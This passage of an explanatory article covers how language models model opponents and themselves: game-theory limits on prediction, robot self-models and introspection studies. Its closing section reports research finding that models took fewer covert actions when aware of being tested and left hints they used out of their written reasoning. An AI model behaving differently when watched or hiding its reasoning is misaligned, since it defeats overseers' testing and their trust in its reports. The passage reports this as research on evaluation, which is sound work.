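Ordinary play requires a player both to estimate what the opponent believes and to choose an action based on that estimate. The study's experiments with GPT-5.4 separate these two abilities. On 54 decisions from recorded games, the model chose the best action 36 times (66.7 per cent) when it had to rely on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 52 times (96.3 per cent) when Xie and colleagues gave it the true belief.

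GPT-5.4 made worse choices when given a belief from a different game than when it used its own estimates, so the content of the belief mattered and the estimates were of some use. But using a correct belief in this game takes very little reasoning, because the model only has to do what the opponent doesn't expect. Suppose the opponent thinks the model will probably choose the left-hand place. If the opponent is hiding, it will go right, so the model should look on the right. If the opponent is seeking, it will look on the left, so the model should hide on the right.

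Inferring the belief from past rounds is much harder. In a larger test with 24 games, GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's belief had an error of 0.0272, compared with 0.0126 for always answering 0.5. Asking the model to report the belief first did not reliably improve its forecast of the opponent's next action.

The past rounds did contain useful information. A predictor trained on such games forecast the opponent's actions with an error of 0.019, while GPT-5.4's error was 0.059. The comparison is not quite fair, because the predictor had trained on many opponents of the same kind, and GPT-5.4 had to identify an unfamiliar program from at most nine rounds. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules, it could follow them almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in working out those rules from past rounds.

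Qwen had a similar difficulty even after training to forecast the opponent's probabilities. Its error was 0.012 when the prompt specified the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it did not. Further training that omitted this information from half the examples reduced the 0.052 error by about a third compared with further training that always included it. Forecasts improved for opponents of levels 1 and 2 but worsened for level 0.

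Mistral had the opposite problem with Noor, since it contained information about her belief but didn't use it. But a single sentence in Noor's story establishes whether she saw the swap, whereas an opponent in hide-and-seek never states its conclusions, and its belief changes after every round.

The rise from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent comes from only six games, one for each combination of role and opponent level, and decisions within a game are not independent. A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size could be quite different in another sample. Xie and colleagues also trained each version of Qwen only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

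A game with two actions is also poor at distinguishing a player who reasons about beliefs from one who reacts to recent moves, because both will often make the same choice. Xie and colleagues propose games in which opponents show the same simple patterns of action and reward, but the two kinds of player would have to choose differently.

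## Can a network model itself, or an agent that is modelling it?

In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek games, two of the opponents chose their moves by predicting what the language model would do. To predict an opponent like that, a player has to work out what the opponent expects it to do, which requires predicting its own behaviour. Modelling an agent that is modelling you therefore requires some kind of self-model.

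### The regress in matching pennies

Anne and Sally each put a coin on the table at the same moment. Anne wins if both coins show the same side, and Sally wins if they differ. Suppose each tries to predict which side the other will show.

1. Sally usually shows heads.
2. Anne predicts this and shows heads.
3. Sally predicts Anne's heads and shows tails.
4. Anne predicts Sally's tails and shows tails.
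5. Sally predicts Anne's tails and shows heads, which is where she began.

The simplest way to end this regress is to stop after a finite number of steps. The winner then depends on where each player stops.

| | Sally stops at step 1 (heads) | Sally stops at step 3 (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Anne stops at step 2 (heads) | Anne wins | Sally wins |
| Anne stops at step 4 (tails) | Sally wins | Anne wins |

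Anne is sure to win if she stops exactly one step after Sally. If Anne continues to step 4 while Sally stops at step 1, Anne loses, even though she has thought further ahead. A player therefore has to infer how far an opponent reasons, which is a hidden trait like a driver's type.

Another solution is a fixed point, a prediction that stays correct when both players know it and respond to it. "Sally will show heads" is not a fixed point, because Anne's response gives Sally a reason to show tails. The only fixed point is the game's equilibrium, in which each player shows heads with probability one half.

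Anne can also use a coarse model that ignores Sally's reasoning and records only how often she has shown heads. If both players do this and always choose the best reply to the record, each player's long-run share of heads approaches one half. But Foster and Young (2001) point out in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that this does not mean either player learns to predict the other. Each player chooses a definite side in every round, but the record the other player keeps gives nearly even odds.

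### Limits on every predictor

No prediction method works against every opponent. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short proof. For any rule that turns the history of a game into a probability that the opponent will go left, there is an opponent who goes left whenever that probability is one half or less, and right otherwise. Against this opponent, the rule's forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round.

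This applies to a network of any size, and to a person or any other program. But to do the opposite of a forecast, the opponent has to know the forecast, for example by running a copy of the predictor. Many opponents can't do that, so the proof doesn't establish how well a network can predict the agents it encounters in practice.

Kalai and Lehrer proved a more hopeful result in 1993. Players who update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

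The condition is hard to meet when both players are learning. Suppose Anne and Sally each believe that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias. After ten rounds in which Sally has shown heads six times, Anne thinks Sally is more likely to show heads than tails, so Anne shows heads with certainty. Her choice depends on a count of Sally's moves, and a coin's tosses don't. Sally's beliefs therefore contain no grain of truth, and the same is true of Anne's.

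Anne could widen her beliefs to include players who count. But then her own best strategy becomes more complicated, and Sally's beliefs have to include that strategy. Nachbar proved that in many games this problem has no solution. He considered a set of strategies for each player, such as all strategies that stay within some limit on complexity. The sets must be neutral, which means roughly that they treat both players alike, include trivial variants of every strategy, and contain a deterministic version of every random one. Then no beliefs can satisfy two conditions at once:

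- each player learns to predict every strategy in the other's set;
- each player has a best strategy that lies within her own set.

For matching pennies, the proof runs as follows.

1. Take any deterministic strategy in Anne's set. Some strategy for Sally beats it in every round, and neutrality ensures that Sally's set contains one.
2. By the first condition, if Anne met that strategy, she would learn to predict that she was going to lose every round.
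3. She would then do better to toss a coin, so her deterministic strategy was not the best one for her beliefs.
4. A random strategy can be best only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are also best. So no strategy in the set is best.

According to the published abstract of *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997), players who choose their best strategies each pick one that their opponent was certain they would not play. The networks below a given size roughly form a neutral set, because changing the output weights can swap left and right. Two such networks could therefore each need to be larger to play as well as possible against the strategies they can predict.

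Nachbar claims only that caution in forming beliefs does not rule out failures of prediction, not that such failures are likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's first condition is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every possible strategy. Norman finds that under this weaker condition, players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games.

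### Why small differences in payoffs matter

Foster and Young reached a stronger conclusion by adding a little private information. In their version of matching pennies, each player's payoffs differ slightly from the standard ones by random amounts, drawn before the first round and known only to that player. The argument is short if the players care only about the current round.

1. If Anne is certain to show heads, a good predictor will know this and show tails. A good predictor in Anne's place would know that too, and show tails herself. So if both predict well, at least one must be choosing at random.
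2. A rational player chooses at random only if both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same to her. If winning with heads is worth 1.02 to Sally, winning with tails 0.97 and losing nothing, this happens only if Anne shows heads with probability 1.02/(1.02 + 0.97), or about 0.513.
3. Sally's forecast of Anne depends on the rounds so far. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so there are at most a million possible forecasts.
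4. Her payoffs come from a continuous range, so the chance that they fit one of these forecasts exactly is zero.

Foster and Young extend the proof to players who plan ahead. Their result holds for any initial beliefs and any way of learning from observed actions. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning the average squared error of her forecasts does not fall to zero. According to the abstract of the published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, substantial errors occur in a positive fraction of rounds, though that fraction may be small.

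The theorem assumes that players are perfectly rational. It doesn't cover a player that chooses almost at random when two actions are worth almost the same, as a network trained on reward often does because it turns the estimated values of its actions into probabilities by a smooth formula. Small departures from perfect rationality may make agents easier to predict.

### Reflective oracles

In computer programs, the regress can be literal. If Anne's program predicts Sally's by running it, and Sally's program predicts Anne's the same way, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) showed that a hypothetical device could give both programs consistent answers.

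An oracle, in the theory of computation, is a device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle receives a program M and a probability p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may itself consult the oracle. The rules are:

- if the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1;
- if it is below p, the oracle answers 0;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

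The last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be false. Always answering 0 fails for the same reason. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program's two outputs are equally likely, and the rules allow a random answer.

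In matching pennies, Anne asks the oracle whether Sally is more likely to show heads than tails, and shows the side it names. Sally asks the same about Anne and shows the opposite side. The oracle's rules can hold for both questions only if each player shows heads with probability one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents who choose their actions by such questions play an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The randomness comes from the oracle, so no player has to decide to randomise.

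*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these oracles to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. Earlier examples were small. In one of them, two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and will always defect after that. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind. If the players also think the other might copy their last move, the best reply is no longer in the set.

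Leike and colleagues' set contains every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, along with the best replies to beliefs about the set. The players don't need to know the game in advance. Each player picks a hypothesis about the world at random, weighted by its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, makes players explore enough to learn. Over time, their strategies come as close as desired to an equilibrium.

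No program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues (2016) prove that some reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning a program can produce a series of answers that approach the right one but can never tell how close it is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, states that that paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies a proof.

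Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the impossibility theorems do not apply. Nachbar requires every random strategy to have a deterministic version in the set of strategies, and their set does not meet this requirement. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can vary by any real number, but Wyeth and colleagues allow only countably many possibilities, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

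All players must use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues doubt that anything in human life corresponds to this. The assumption is important in games with several equilibria. When two cars meet where the road narrows, "Anne goes first" and "Sally goes first" are both equilibria, and a shared oracle ensures that the drivers expect the same one. Copies of one network may agree on who goes first because they have the same weights, but nothing guarantees that networks from different companies will agree.

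### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents designed to predict their own actions and observations as a single stream. They start out uncertain about both themselves and others, and learn about both from the same history. In the standard theory, by contrast, an agent predicts how the world will respond to each action but treats its own choice as something outside that world.

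What such an agent learns about itself can then be evidence about others. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues: 1 point each for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 if only one player defects. With probability q the other player is an exact copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise it is a stranger who cooperates half the time. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, its expected scores are

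cooperate: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q
defect: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q.

It should therefore cooperate if q is above one half. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only the effects of its action. Neither player's choice affects the other's, so the agent should defect, which earns 1 point more whatever the other player does. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues argue for evidential reasoning when agents are similar, and prove that their agents settle into a new kind of equilibrium in which such cooperation is possible.

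The proof assumes a grain of truth. To guarantee one, Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles, along with a prior that covers every computable universe and favours simple ones. They say these ideal agents have theory of mind of infinite order. No real network could run the procedure. But language models also predict a stream in which their own outputs alternate with the responses they receive, so Meulemans and colleagues think the theory is a useful idealisation of agents built from language models.

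### When training rewards a self-model

An agent gains nothing from knowing one of its own traits if the trait never varies or if the same action is best in every case, just as with knowing another agent's type. An autopilot with fixed constants k and m doesn't need a record of them, and a chess network doesn't need a record of its weights, because each system already acts through these values.

A chess program can still gain from predicting its own choices. AlphaZero's network learns to predict which moves its search will favour, and the search uses these predictions to decide what to examine. By the definition used here, this is a narrow self-model, because it carries information about the program's future behaviour and the program uses that information. Wyeth and colleagues describe an ideal agent that goes further, doing no planning search and evaluating each action by predicting what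 it will do afterwards.

An agent gains more from modelling itself if its body can change. Suppose a robot can step across a gap or walk round it. Stepping across earns 1 if it succeeds and −3 if it falls, while walking round earns 0. The robot steps across successfully 95 per cent of the time with a healthy leg and 40 per cent with a damaged one.

| | Value of crossing | Best action |
|---|---|---|
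| Healthy leg | 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 | Cross |
| Damaged leg | 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 | Walk round |

If the leg is damaged in one episode out of five, a robot that always crosses earns an average of 0.36, while one that can detect the state of its leg earns 0.64. If the leg never fails in training, learning to monitor it does not raise the robot's average.

Roboticists have usually trained body models directly instead of relying on reward to produce them. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described a four-legged robot that inferred its own structure by moving and comparing the results with candidate models of its body, which were physical simulations, not neural networks. It used the best model to work out how to walk. After the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new gait.

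*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network to predict, from the positions of a robot arm's joints, whether the arm occupies a given point in space. The network was accurate to about 1 per cent of the workspace, and the robot used it to plan movements around obstacles and to detect damage. It is a self-model in a full sense, since the robot acts on it, but it was explicitly trained to be one. It represents the arm's shape but not the robot's knowledge or goals.

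A language model that has to judge its own abilities is in a similar position to the robot at the gap. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time on half of its questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. The model averages 0.2 per question if it answers everything, and 0.4 if it answers only the half it is good at and says "I don't know" to the rest. If wrong answers scored 0 instead, it should always answer, and knowing its own limits would not raise its score.

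Training on human text does less to encourage a self-model, because the language model is learning to predict what people wrote. It might still learn about itself from later training that rewards its own outputs, or from further training on questions about its behaviour.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

A language model can describe itself correctly without examining its own internal state, for example by repeating descriptions of it from its training data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of the same behaviour. They asked questions about hypothetical cases, such as whether the model would continue the sequence 1, 4, 6 with an even or an odd number. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the sequence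 separately to see how it continued.

Before training, models did no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's average accuracy on kinds of task left out of the training rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

The main test compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of another model given the same information. Llama 3.1 70B learned to predict itself, and GPT-4o, which is generally more capable, learned to predict Llama from the same number of examples. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour through further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour.

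"Looking Inward" suggests that the model may simulate itself. To say whether its next number would be even, it could work out the number internally and then check it. This would explain why Llama predicts its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does, since GPT-4o has to learn Llama's peculiarities from examples, whereas Llama can use its own weights. It would also fit the models' difficulty in predicting properties of long outputs, such as stories. A story takes hundreds of passes through the network, which a model cannot fit into the single pass before it starts to answer.

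The training didn't improve performance on related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song and colleagues, also warns that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ in their training data or built-in biases. The study compared models' judgements about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

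Similar tests with temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, were also negative. A model can often infer from a text it has just written whether its temperature was high or low, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that another model, given the same prompt and text, could do so just as well.

### Describing trained habits

Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. They trained some models to make risky choices and others to write insecure code, using examples that did not describe the habit in words. The models could then describe it when asked. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code could say that its code was insecure.

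A model could describe its own habits without observing its behaviour. Training on risky choices might strengthen a general representation of risk, which then affects both the model's choices and how it describes itself. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites a finding by Bozoukov and colleagues that a single direction in the model's activations, specific to the habit, can capture the effect. This finding fits the explanation. Such a direction could count as a self-model if the self-description depends on it, but it might only be a shared cause of the habit and the description.

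In a related experiment, Plunkett and colleagues made it harder for models to guess the right answer. They trained the models to base decisions on several features with randomly chosen weights, and the models then reported these weights accurately. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) consider the controls strong, but note that the models may be recalling stored facts about themselves instead of monitoring how they decide.

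### Detecting a change to the activations

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested monitoring more directly. The experiment changes a model's activations by adding a direction that represents a concept, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Since nothing in the prompt reveals the change, a correct report has to depend on the model's internal state. Some of Anthropic's Claude models detected these changes more often than chance would explain.

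Singh and colleagues accept that this result depends on internal states, but question what the models detect. In an experiment with only normal and altered trials, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. So they added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four models with publicly available weights often reported an injection there too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude model Lindsey used, because it is not accessible outside Anthropic.

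Lederman and Mahowald also found that the models they studied could detect that something had happened, but could not reliably identify which concept had been injected.

Singh and colleagues also examined tests in which a model must predict labels that researchers derived from its own activations. In one, a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, such as by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The test's designers measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer and sorted the results into three classes, which the model had to predict from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

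| Model and belief measured | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The probe couldn't access the later layers, where the conflict takes place, so the names alone are enough to reach these scores. The models may not have relied on the names, but their success is no evidence that they can read their own activations.

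Singh and colleagues require more for introspection than access to internal states. They want evidence that the model represents its own representations, as a program might read a description of its memory instead of just using what is stored there. Even the finding that Llama predicts its own behaviour better than GPT-4o predicts Llama's would not meet this standard, because Llama could get its advantage simply by running its usual computation. Lindsey also separates self-modelling from introspection, and takes the self-prediction results to indicate that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are, but not to demonstrate that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

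The definition of a self-model used here is less demanding, and a model that simulates its own answer would meet it. For most of these experiments, nobody has yet identified the internal state involved or intervened on it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) partly does this by training models to report simple internal signals whose values the researchers can set. It finds that some of the components that detect injected changes also help to report signals that arise naturally. However, it does not settle whether models have special access to their own states before such training. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

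### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a safety test has information about the tester, an agent that is modelling it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The share of cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental reinforcement-learning run.

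The measurement came from the reasoning the model wrote before acting, so an increase could mean that the model had become better at recognising tests, or more likely to mention a suspicion it would previously have left out. Written reasoning is an incomplete record. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in a prompt, and models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The true rate of awareness could therefore have been higher than the measured rate, both before and after training.

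Recognising a test also requires little self-knowledge. Tests often have contrived details, such as a file that reveals a secret at a convenient moment, and a model could learn to associate these with the word "test", just as it learns to recognise spam. It would then be modelling its situation but not its own traits. A self-model would have to add something, such as a prediction of what the model would do if nobody were watching.

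Awareness of being tested can affect a model's behaviour even without a self-model. Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested and more when they were not. Testers want to predict what a model will do in ordinary use, but the test can change what it does. This is a practical form of the regress in matching pennies, because testers could make the test more realistic and further training could make the model better at spotting the remaining differences.
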